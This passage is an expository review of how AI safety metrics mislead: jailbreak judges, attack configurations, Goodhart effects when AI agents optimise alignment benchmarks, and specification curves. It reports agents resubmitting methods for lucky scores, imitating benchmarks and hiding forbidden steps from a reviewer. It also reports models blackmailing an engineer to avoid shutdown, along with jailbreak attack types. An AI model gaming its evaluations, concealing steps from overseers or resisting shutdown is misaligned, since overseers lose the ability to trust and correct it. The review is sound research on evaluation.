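Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that classifies about 80% of each model's answers correctly. If the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 46%. If it catches 90% of the second model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 60%. Equal accuracy therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison, and researchers need to report both kinds of error for each model and each attack.

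The choice of judge has reversed published rankings of how vulnerable models are to attack. Chouldechova and colleagues point to a 2024 study in which the same attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge. Under a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

### Eight attacks and three judges

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on 50 harmful requests and three older open-weight models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. They scored the results with three judges:

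- Keyword matching, a form of phrase matching, counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success.
- A fine-tuned classifier gives each answer a risk score, and a score above 0.5 is a success.
- A rubric judge, the model Qwen3-30B, follows the written instructions of an earlier benchmark called StrongREJECT. It decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0. Any other answer scores (specific + convincing − 2) ÷ 8, and a score above 0.5 is a success.

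The table gives the average rate over the three models for four of the attacks and for all eight.

| Type of attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation-based attacks ranked first of the eight under keyword matching and last under the rubric judge. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final answers from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such an answer as a success because it contains no refusal, while the rubric judge counts it as a refusal because it has no useful content. The classifier counted 40 of the 50 answers as successes, so at least 21 of those must have been translations.

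Across all eight attacks, the keyword and rubric rankings have a correlation of about −0.46. With so few attacks, this is weak evidence of an inverse relationship, but a researcher could not use either ranking to predict the other. Vicuna was still the most vulnerable of the three models under both judges.

Nguyen and colleagues ran the full experiment once, did no significance tests, and did not validate the keyword list or the rubric judge against independent human labels for these answers. The difference between 144 and 4 successes out of 150 cases is still too large to be sampling noise. Persuasion's first place under the rubric judge is less certain, because the judge, Qwen3-30B, also wrote the persuasive prompts and may rate the answers they produce more highly.

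Measured attack success rates can vary with the judge model even when the rubric or the instructions stay fixed. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) gave three small judge models the same instructions, and the measured success rate of one gradient-based attack ranged from 6% to 88%. They propose splitting the judgement into steps instead. One model is given only the answer and infers what request it fulfils. Another writes five decoy requests that resemble the original. A model then compares the inferred request with each decoy and picks the one that asks for the same thing as the original, or neither. The attack counts as successful if the inferred request wins most of the comparisons.

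This method reduced the spread between judge models from 82 points to 12. It also had the lowest average error against human labels of the methods Davis and colleagues tested. A small spread alone is little evidence of accuracy, since judges that always answered "no" would have no spread. The method is deliberately cautious and misses some harmful answers that are too incomplete to reveal the request.

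### A lead that became a deficit

Nguyen and colleagues also changed the number of attempts while keeping the rubric judge, and this reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna. In the original set-up, the rewriting attack could use up to 25 answers per request, from five separate searches of up to five rounds, and scored 64%. The fictional-scenario attack got one answer and scored 32%. When both could use at most five answers, rewriting fell to 16% and the fictional scenario rose to 66%.

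The number of answers does not explain the whole change, because the rewriting attack also went from five searches to one, losing four starting points. The number of answers better explains the other attack's rise from 32% to 66%. If every request had a 32% chance of success on each attempt, five independent attempts would succeed 85% of the time. The measured 66% suggests that some requests were much harder than others.

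In a further test, Llama 2 received each of the 50 unmodified requests 100 times. With one answer per request, none of the three judges had found any successes. With 100 answers per request, the success rates were 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric judge. Repeated sampling evidently produced some harmful answers, but false alarms matter a great deal with this many attempts. A judge that wrongly marked only 0.7% of answers as harmful would report a 50% success rate even if the model never gave a harmful answer. An informal reading of the answers put the rate at about 42%, which suggests that most of the rubric judge's successes were genuine. A single refusal is therefore poor evidence that a model will keep refusing.

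### Checking judges against human labels

Human labels can show which judges are more accurate if the labellers and the judges use the same definition of success. In September 2026, Mu's *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* compared six evaluators with human verdicts on two sets of answers. One set had 400 answers, including refusals. The other had 330 answers and no refusals, which made it harder to judge. People had labelled 73 of those 330 answers as successful attacks.

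JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, came first on both sets, with accuracies of 92.3% and 95.2%. The StrongREJECT rubric came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%. Judges that gave a single overall verdict did worse. Each set comes from the creators of one of the six evaluators, and their idea of success could favour their own evaluator, but JADES also came first on the set that its creators did not make. Five of the six evaluators used the same judge model, which isolates the effect of the method, though the ranking might change with another model.

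When most attacks fail, accuracy can make a judge look better than it is. On the harder set, labelling every answer a failure would be 78% accurate. The JailbreakBench judge scored 85.5%, and Mu's figures imply that it labelled about 85 answers as successes, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. The attack success rate based on its labels would still be 26%, close to the true 22%, because the two kinds of error partly cancel. But if the 30 false positives came mainly from one attack, that attack would look far stronger than it was.

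A judge model that samples its output can also give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge rated it harmful every time. Requiring repeated verdicts lowers the success rate, whereas allowing more attempts raises it. If a judge accepts a borderline jailbreak 80% of the time, it will accept it ten times in a row only 11% of the time. Requiring ten verdicts instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points but did not change the ranking of the three attacks. At temperature 0, the judge's verdicts did not vary, so the extra checks had no effect. The evaluation set had only ten requests, so these effect sizes are rough.

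### Reporting success across configurations

Most attacks have settings, and papers often report only the best one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, proposed in May 2026 that researchers should also report the mean rate over all the configurations they tried and the *union*, the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeded. The idea resembles a specification curve. They tested two types of attack on 100 requests:

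| Attack and model | Configurations | Best | Mean | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| Iterative, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| Encoding, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Encoding, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Encoding, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

The union exceeded the best single configuration by 18 to 33 points. Maple and colleagues conclude that different configurations succeed on different requests, and that a developer who defends only against the best one will remain vulnerable on many requests. But the union also gets more attempts (36 per request in the encoding experiment, compared with one for the best configuration), so part of the gap may come from repetition alone. Running the best configuration 36 times per request would show how much.

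The mean success rate depends on which configurations the researcher includes. For the encoding attack on Mistral-7B, the mean was 15.9% across all 36 configurations, most of which hardly ever worked, but about 66% across the six that shared the most effective value of one setting. A mean is therefore informative only alongside the full list of configurations and their success rates.

### Pairing each rate with a baseline

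Even a carefully measured attack success rate does not show how much the attack contributed, because a model may also answer the same request without the attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which the industry and academic consortium MLCommons released in October 2026, tests eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first unmodified and then under eleven attacks. It defines the *resilience gap* as the share of answers that are unsafe under attack minus the share that are unsafe without one. Both shares count individual answers, so extra attempts cannot inflate them.

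Overall, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% under attack, an increase of 7.57 points. Accounting for the baseline matters most for particular kinds of harm. Under attack, the models gave unsafe answers to similar shares of requests about violent crime (16.7%) and requests for sexual content (17.7%), but without an attack the shares were 1.6% and 20.3%. The unsafe share therefore rose by 15.1 points for violent crime and fell by 2.6 points for sexual content.

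The judge also found fewer unsafe answers from three of the eight models with the attacks than without them. The models may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the disguised requests, or the judge may have failed to understand the answers. The benchmark cannot distinguish these explanations.

Subtracting a baseline removes some of the judge's error. If the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in both conditions, its false positives cancel, and the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. The measured gap then has the right sign but is too small. The assumption of equal error rates is doubtful here, since answers to disguised requests are harder to judge. On a separate set of human-labelled answers, the MLCommons judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those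 error rates, even a perfectly safe model would have a measured unsafe share of 37.9%, twice the share that the benchmark found under attack. The judge must therefore have made errors at different rates in the benchmark, so researchers cannot use the published error rates to correct the benchmark's results.

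## What happens when the metric becomes a target

Researchers also use metrics to decide what to build. They try many training methods and keep the one with the highest score, or train a model until its score stops improving. Optimising a score can make it a worse measure of the construct, a problem often called Goodhart's law.

Three things can raise a method's score on a jailbreak test: real progress, such as learning to recognise disguised harmful requests; progress that counts only on this metric, such as learning to refuse everything; and luck on a few borderline answers. Picking the method with the highest score favours methods with a lot of any of these. Scoring the winner again on new questions of the same kind removes the luck, but a model that refuses everything still does well. Detecting that requires a different metric, such as the refusal rate on harmless requests, which is a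 fair test only if nobody used it to pick the winner.

### The best of 150 noisy scores

Suppose an untrained model passes half of a 200-question test, and researchers try 150 training methods that all have no effect. Each method's true pass rate is 50%, and its measured rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200), or 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 150 independent scores is on average about 2.65 standard errors above the true value, so the best-scoring method will typically score about 59%. It appears to close 19% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. On 200 new questions, it would score 50% on average.

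Using several tests helps, because a useless method then has to be lucky on all of them. With three such tests, the winner's average gain falls to about 5.4 points, or 11% of the gap.

In a real search the methods differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If the true pass rates and the errors both follow normal distributions, the expected genuine share of the lead over the average method is

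variance of true pass rates ÷ (variance of true pass rates + variance of errors).

If errors are 3.5 points and true pass rates vary by 10 points (one standard deviation), 89% of the lead is real. If the true rates vary by 2 points, only about a quarter is real. Selecting on a noisy score therefore works well when the candidates are very different and poorly when they are nearly identical.

### Ten alignment failures, each with a fixed score

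*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a search of this kind in which AI agents did the research. The agents, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to reduce ten alignment failures in open-weight models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score from a separate evaluator, posted the score to a shared leaderboard and tried again. Before each training run, the agent also wrote a description of its method that it could not change afterwards, which is a limited form of preregistration.

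Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the evaluator calculated

share of gap closed = (new score − untrained model's score) ÷ (perfect score − untrained model's score).

The agents' target was the geometric mean of these shares, which is the *n*th root of their product for *n* benchmarks. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero.

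The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking (in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants), 82% for deception, 67% for jailbreaks and 26% for sycophancy. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure on benchmarks of about 200 questions each. These numbers are similar to those in the worked example, so luck alone probably doesn't explain even the smallest gain. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the best of so many noisy scores biases the results upwards.

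The same bias affects the comparison with people. Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers to propose methods, with up to eight hours per idea and no chance to revise after seeing a score. Anthropic's summary, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, reports that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and humans closed 20%. But the human figure is the average of six proposals, while the agents' figure averages only the best method from each of several searches. When the summary compares the best agent method with the best human one, the agents' method is only 20% better.

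### Tests that nobody optimised

For each of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues hid an extra benchmark from the agents. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. They also ran open-ended audits with Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test, and a judge then scores the worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. They used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to audit, so only the audits played no part in the selection. In the audits, the chosen methods were safer than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length.

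The size of the improvement did not always carry over. For two failures, the paper gives exact scores from 100 audits per method:

| Failure | Gap closed on target benchmarks | Audit score, untrained | Audit score, best method | Share of possible audit improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 82% | 7.5 | 5.7 | 28% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 8.7 | 2.1 | 86% |

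The two methods look equally successful on the target metric, but the one for deception changed the audit scores far less. The last column is calculated here from those scores. It is only a rough comparison, because a judge's 1-to-10 scale doesn't measure the same thing as a share of questions passed.

Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower down the two leaderboards. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard scored 5.4, no worse than the winner's 5.7, and a method from the middle of the prompt injection leaderboard scored 2.5, against the winner's 2.1. The audits therefore detected almost no improvement between the middle and the top. One method at the bottom of the deception leaderboard had a small positive score on the target metric but made the model significantly worse in the audits, at 8.1 against 7.5 for no training. With only four methods per failure, Chen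 and colleagues cannot tell why the gains appeared to level off. The benchmarks may have stopped providing useful information, the small models may have reached their limit, or the gains may have continued too slowly to detect.

Improvements carried over less reliably when the target was narrower. In one experiment, the agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method was specific to one benchmark, but their chart shows that it also closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the hidden benchmark from the main study. A team that used only InjecAgent as its second benchmark would have concluded that the improvement was general, so the choice of second metric is also a researcher degree of freedom.

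When agents optimised a single jailbreak benchmark, they could easily raise the score by making the model refuse more. On HarmBench, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that did not. Chen and colleagues had set a limit on such refusals in advance and rejected the methods that exceeded it. Even the methods that passed barely generalised to other refusal tests, where the winners for three jailbreak benchmarks changed the average score by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

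A second metric can also be too imprecise to detect damage. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores on knowledge, maths or instruction following, and they report that the winning methods preserved general capability. Yet instruction-following scores fell for all ten winners, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check used 200 prompts and could detect only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the falls could be noise, but it is hard to attribute all ten to chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged.

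*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), an earlier Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, shows how a held-out test can share the target's flaws. Agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The metric was how much of the performance gap between the weak model and a properly trained strong one each method closed. The agents reached 0.97, while two of the researchers reached 0.23 after tuning existing methods for a week. On maths problems, though, agents found that the most frequent answer was often correct, which let them score well without solving the intended problem. Such shortcuts also worked on the harder held-out questions, which came from a similar process.

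Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets. When they moved two methods from chat data to maths and coding, the best one worked on both, but the other failed on coding. In a trial with Anthropic's production training system, one of the agents' best methods gained 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise.

### Resubmitting in the hope of a better score

The agents in the August study sometimes exploited luck deliberately. Chen and colleagues used an AI monitor to check all 1,601 attempts and excluded 39 (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight they tried to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one category.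 Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three of its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

Resubmitting a model can raise its best score because scores vary between submissions. If repeated scores for the same model have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten will be about 3 points above the model's average. That can be enough to move a model near the top of a leaderboard into first place.

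The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor recognised. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure concentrates agents' mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic about this study because Opus 4.8's written reasoning still tends to reveal its attempts to cheat, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

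Agents can also spend a whole project resubmitting the same work. In *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, researchers at Arcadia Impact asked agents to improve a blog post judged by a language model. One part of the judging scored the same text 5.75 once and 3.0 another time. The agents kept resubmitting the post even when the researchers told them to try something new, so it had barely changed after about 150 submissions.

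In Arcadia's most successful run, the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately. Because they could not raise it further, they designed harder tests of their own and found a way to give a model a hidden behaviour that survives further training. Arcadia's evidence comes from three case studies, although repeat runs of two of them went similarly.

### Training on cases like the test

Training a model directly on examples that resemble a test can stop the score from reflecting what the test is meant to measure, even without cheating or luck. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where a model might, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The metric was the average rate of misbehaviour in three scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging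 research and framing someone for a crime. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.

| Additional training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
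| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Judged by this test alone, the last two datasets are equally good. But on separate automated audits covering a wider range of misbehaviour, training on similar dilemmas brought no improvement, while the model trained on advice did best of those compared. The advice data differ more from the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only advises. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like cases risky, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such cases, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

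Other kinds of training also generalized. Anthropic trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs behaving well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The researchers tested many versions of their datasets on the same dilemmas, so choosing the best results may have overstated the effect, but it could hardly account for a drop of 46 percentage points.

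Scores on the original blackmail test have since improved greatly, but a later post on Anthropic's alignment blog reports new failures in other simulated workplaces, including agents that altered records or hid a code change.

### Whether alignment auditing should have a score to maximise

Researchers disagree about whether their field should adopt shared targets. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (August 2025), the Anthropic researcher Sam Marks proposed one for alignment auditing, the practice of investigating a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. Researchers would build models with known hidden problems, give an AI agent various tools for investigating them, and measure how often the agent finds the problems. A new tool would count as progress if it raised the agent's success rate.

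Marks argues that other branches of machine learning advance faster because their researchers agree on what counts as progress. Without such agreement, newcomers don't know what to work on, a few senior figures decide what matters, and nobody can tell which approaches deserve more investment. With a shared score, claims about auditing techniques would also have to meet a common standard. Developers of these techniques often design their own evaluations, which makes the techniques hard to compare.

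Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that great science produces new concepts, and that nobody can specify in advance which measurements those concepts will improve. A physicist after Galileo could not have chosen a metric that led to relativity. Ngo argued that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics" because they mislead people, and that junior researchers should learn to understand misalignment rather than optimise someone else's proxy.

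Marks agreed with the quoted sentence, but wrote that he was defending one particular metric and that Ngo had not shown it was a bad one. Two other commenters had more specific doubts. Ryan Greenblatt worried that the test models would differ too much from the dangerous systems that matter most. Fabien Roger expected most techniques to either fail or succeed almcompletely on a given model, so a rise from 50% to 60% would mean little. He thought most of the value lay in building good test models. Marks acknowledged that building them was the hard part. At the time, there was only one high-quality model for open-ended audits. It had taken 8 to 12 person-months to build, and his team had used it both to develop their agents and to test them.

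In March 2026, Marks and colleagues released a larger set of test models, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), with 56 models that have hidden behaviours they do not disclose when asked. *AuditBench* found that a tool can uncover useful evidence and still fail to help the auditing agent, so a tool's score when tested alone may not predict how much it helps in an audit.

The training experiments suggest that researchers can identify a bad metric by checking whether improvements on it hold up under a different metric. Gains against prompt injection largely held up, gains against deception shrank, and gains from training on test-like dilemmas mostly disappeared. Auditing researchers could check their score the same way. Marks suggests testing agents on problems that arose naturally, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy. If tools that help with purpose-built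 models also help with these problems, the score measures something real. That result would answer Greenblatt's concern better than Ngo's, since the most important advance might not improve any score researchers have thought of yet.

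## Running and reporting many defensible analyses

Checking a result against a second metric is useful, but researchers can still choose that metric after seeing the answer it gives. A more thorough approach is to run every defensible analysis and report all the results. Sara Steegen and colleagues introduced this as *multiverse analysis* in 2016. In 2020 Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson published a version called the *specification curve*, which includes a standard plot and a statistical test. A *specification* is one complete set of choices, such as a particular judge, cut-off and rule for refusals.

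### The procedure

The first four steps below follow Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, and the specification curve adds the last two:

1. List the decisions that the researchers could have made differently.
2. For each decision, list the defensible options.
3. Combine the options in every possible way and remove the combinations that make no sense.
4. Run the analysis for each remaining combination.
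5. Sort the results from lowest to highest and plot them, with a grid underneath that marks the choices behind each one.
6. Test the whole set of results against chance.

Three judges, four cut-offs and two rules for refusals make 24 specifications. Reporting all 24 results makes it easy to see if the low ones all come from the same judge. When there are too many specifications to run, researchers can run a random sample.

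Linde and colleagues applied the method to a study that had found that news outlets cover China more if their country trades more with it. They varied six decisions, including the list of search words and the statistical model, and ran 144 specifications. All 144 estimates were positive, in line with the original finding, but some of their 95% intervals included zero, so the finding's statistical significance depended on the analysis.

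The last step is necessary because specifications are not independent. Suppose training method B is significantly better than method A in 30 of 40 specifications. All 40 use the same answers, so one lucky batch could have produced most of the 30. To find out how often chance does this, researchers shuffle the labels "A" and "B" among the trained models, recompute all 40 results, and repeat this perhaps 500 times. If only 5 of the 500 shuffles give 30 or more significant results in favour of B, chance would produce such a one-sided curve about 1% of the time. Shuffling leaves the correlations between specifications intact, so the test accounts for them.

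In an alignment experiment, researchers should shuffle whole training runs rather than individual answers, because answers from the same trained model resemble each other. This requires more runs than many studies have. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so with three runs per method the p-value cannot fall below 5%.

### 2,430 versions of one experiment

Vaccaro used a specification curve to show how much results can vary in experiments on language models. She tested for *anchoring*, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Her anchoring index is zero if the number has no effect, positive if estimates move towards it and negative if they move away. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

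One study tested whether language models anchor, meaning that their estimates shift toward a number they have been shown. It combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and a reasonable estimate, three ways of presenting the number, five questions, and two rules for outliers, which makes 2,430 specifications. The anchoring index ranged from strongly negative to above 1.0. Depending on which specifications they reported, researchers could conclude that language models anchor as people do, that they do not anchor, or that their estimates move away from the number.

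Reporting several analyses does not prevent cherry-picking if the researcher selects which ones to report. Vaccaro gives the example of a paper that reports consistent anchoring in three models from different families. This looks robust, but the researchers could have tested many more models and reported only three that agreed. She calls this an "illusion of robustness". Suppose each of nine models is equally likely to show anchoring or its reverse, purely by chance. Three models chosen in advance would all show anchoring 12.5% of the time, but at least three of the nine would show it 91% of the time.

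Vaccaro offers the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models really anchor. The wide range of estimates is not evidence that they don't. Some models may anchor and others may not, in which case the variation reflects real differences between models. Even if the true effect were the same everywhere, the highest and lowest of 2,430 noisy estimates would be far apart.

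### Analysts who choose for themselves

With AI agents, researchers can now explore analytic choices with little effort and without listing them first. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and left the rest of the analysis to them. The three datasets covered red cards in football, a trial of AI help for programmers, and television news and political views. The agents used four language models and five personas. One persona's instructions described the hypothesis as implausible, while the most extreme persona's instructions encouraged the agent to search for an analysis that supported the hypothesis.

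An AI auditor approved 3,303 of 4,946 runs. Even the approved analyses of the television question included both positive and negative effects. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the most sceptical and the most confirmation-seeking persona by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming trial. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference, while telling them to look for support caused the large shifts. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs by the two confirmation-seeking personas and less than a quarter of the others, which reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

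The share of analyses that support a hypothesis depends on who ran them and what they wanted, so it is not the probability that the hypothesis is true. The agents are more useful for finding out whether a published method leaves important choices open. When Bertran and colleagues gave them one human team's documented method for analysing the football data, the agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the choices the team had not written down made little difference.

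### Isolating the effect of the metric

Vaccaro used the same index throughout, and Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity to estimate, so neither study shows what happens when the outcome metric changes. Their results vary because of differences in models, prompts, questions and statistical choices.

To separate the sources of variation, researchers can change one choice at a time and keep the rest the same. Suppose a training method changes a safety score by these amounts, in percentage points:

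| | Metric X | Metric Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | +8 | −1 |
| Model 2 | +6 | −3 |

Changing the metric moves the result by 9 points and changing the model moves it by 2, so the disagreement comes mainly from the metric. A plot of the four results without their labels would show only that they range from −3 to +8.

*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (Lu, Zhu and Li, 2026) isolated the effect of scoring by rescoring two methods' saved predictions. The methods had to find relationships between people, places and things in documents. The paper compared how much better each method did within a sentence than across sentences, a gap researchers often report. With the original answer key, the first method's gap was 0.0309 larger than the second's (95% interval 0.0167 to 0.0455). With a revised key that added missing answers, it was 0.0053 smaller (−0.0190 to 0.0086). The second interval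 includes zero, so the clear difference disappeared, but the results don't establish a reversal.

The study found 13 cases in which a change in scoring reversed the order of two methods. Ten came from a single choice about the cut-off above which a prediction counts, three from the answer key, and none from the scoring formula. The cut-off resembles those that alignment researchers apply to a judge's scores, but these proportions may not hold for alignment experiments. The answer-key result is exploratory, and the study's registered plan was amended 147 times.

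Lu and colleagues propose declaring a tie whenever the listed scoring methods disagree. On translation data, this rule caught all 14 reversals among the listed methods, but only 73% of those in held-out data. On the relationship task, it caught 3 of 13. Many of the ties it declared were also false, since human ratings separated the systems in 66% of them for German–English and 88% for Chinese–English, although ties under a single metric were wrong about as often.

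Changing the answer format can change both the prompt and the metric. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, asked five models the same 70 questions about sycophancy in two formats. With multiple-choice answers, GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy most often, at 57.1% against 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. With open-ended answers, Opus 4.6 scored higher than GPT-5.2, at 75.0% against 60.0%. Software scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so the reversal could come from the models' behaviour, the scoring, or both.

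### A safety finding under 18 specifications

Gringras's main experiment tested whether *scaffolds*, programs that organise a model's work into several steps, make models less safe. It scored 60,112 responses from six models on four benchmarks, which measured social bias (BBQ), truthfulness (TruthfulQA), sycophancy, and whether models refuse the right requests (XSTest and OR-Bench). One scaffold, *map-reduce*, splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately, and combines the answers. It lowered the share of safe responses from 75.9% to 68.6%.

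The main specification curve varied three choices:

- Benchmarks: all four, all but sycophancy, or all but the refusal benchmark.
- Models: all six, all but DeepSeek V3.2, or all but Opus 4.6.
- Unreadable answers: count them as unsafe or drop them.

Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in all 18 specifications. The odds of a safe response were 27% to 49% lower than without a scaffold. In a wider, exploratory specification curve, map-reduce significantly lowered safety in 233 of the 256 specifications that included it (91%).

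Every specification behind the 18 results includes both BBQ and TruthfulQA, the two benchmarks on which map-reduce lowered the score, so the results are less reassuring than they look. The score fell by about 8 points on BBQ and 19.3 on TruthfulQA, but it rose by 8.4 on the refusal benchmark and barely changed on sycophancy. A curve based only on refusal and sycophancy would have shown an improvement. The finding holds when a model is excluded or unreadable answers are handled differently, but not for every choice of safety benchmarks.

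The wider curve revealed an unstable result. A scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer lowered safety by 0.8 points in the main analysis, but 74.2% of the specifications for this scaffold in the wider curve showed a significant improvement. Gringras had decided in advance that a difference of less than 2 points would not matter in practice, so the 0.8-point fall was too small to count. A reader who saw only one of the two curves could have taken it as established that the scaffold lowers safety, or that it improves safety, depending on the curve.

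Gringras also warns that counting significant results does not test the curve as a whole. The preregistered plan was for 1,000 to 2,000 specifications and 500 shuffles, but the published curves have 18 and 384 specifications and no joint test. This probably matters little for map-reduce, because its main effect is many times its standard error, but it matters more for the small effects of the other scaffolds.

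Changing the scoring method affected the results more than anything in the main curve. Gringras rescored five exploratory findings with a keyword search for refusals instead of a judge model. Only one finding, a fall in over-refusal, stayed about the same. The keyword search showed a 28.6-point fall in agreement between settings where the judge found no change. It also put the rate at which intermediate answers leaked information at 39.3%, compared with 4.4% for the judge.

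Even a result that holds in every specification can have a mundane cause. Map-reduce usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it split up a question, so the model answered each part without seeing the options. On 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, restoring them recovered 40% to 91% of the measured fall in safety for four models, but none for Llama 4. Much of that fall may therefore reflect missing information rather than worse values.

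A specification curve also cannot reveal an error that all the specifications share. In a side experiment, Gringras's software sometimes read the word "I" at the start of an answer as a choice of option I. The gap between two commercial scaffolds was 48 points before this error was corrected and 15 points after. Gringras found the error by reading the raw answers.

The study also divides the variation in scores among its sources. The choice of benchmark accounts for 15.1%, the model for 1.5% and the scaffold for 0.5%. Much of the benchmark's share reflects that some benchmarks are harder than others, so it doesn't show that the metric matters 30 times as much as the scaffold. Without a scaffold, models gave safe responses 90.8% of the time on BBQ and 33.8% on sycophancy. A harder benchmark lowers every scaffold's score but may not change which one looks safer. The *interaction* between scaffold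 and benchmark, meaning how much a scaffold's effect depends on the benchmark, is more relevant. It accounts for another 1.5%, about three times as much as the scaffold's average effect.

### Explaining the metric that disagrees

When most metrics agree and one does not, the exception may have a simple explanation. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a 2025 claim by Liwei Jiang and colleagues that language models give answers so similar that they threaten human creativity. Jiang and colleagues had concluded that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether rewording the prompt would be enough to make answers more varied.

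They asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, using a plain prompt and five rewordings, and collected 50 answers from each model to each prompt. They converted every answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning as a direction in space. They then measured diversity in three ways:

- Rao's Q: the average dissimilarity between two answers.
- Effective rank: roughly how many independent directions the answers vary in.
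- Participation ratio: another measure of the number of directions, less sensitive to minor ones.

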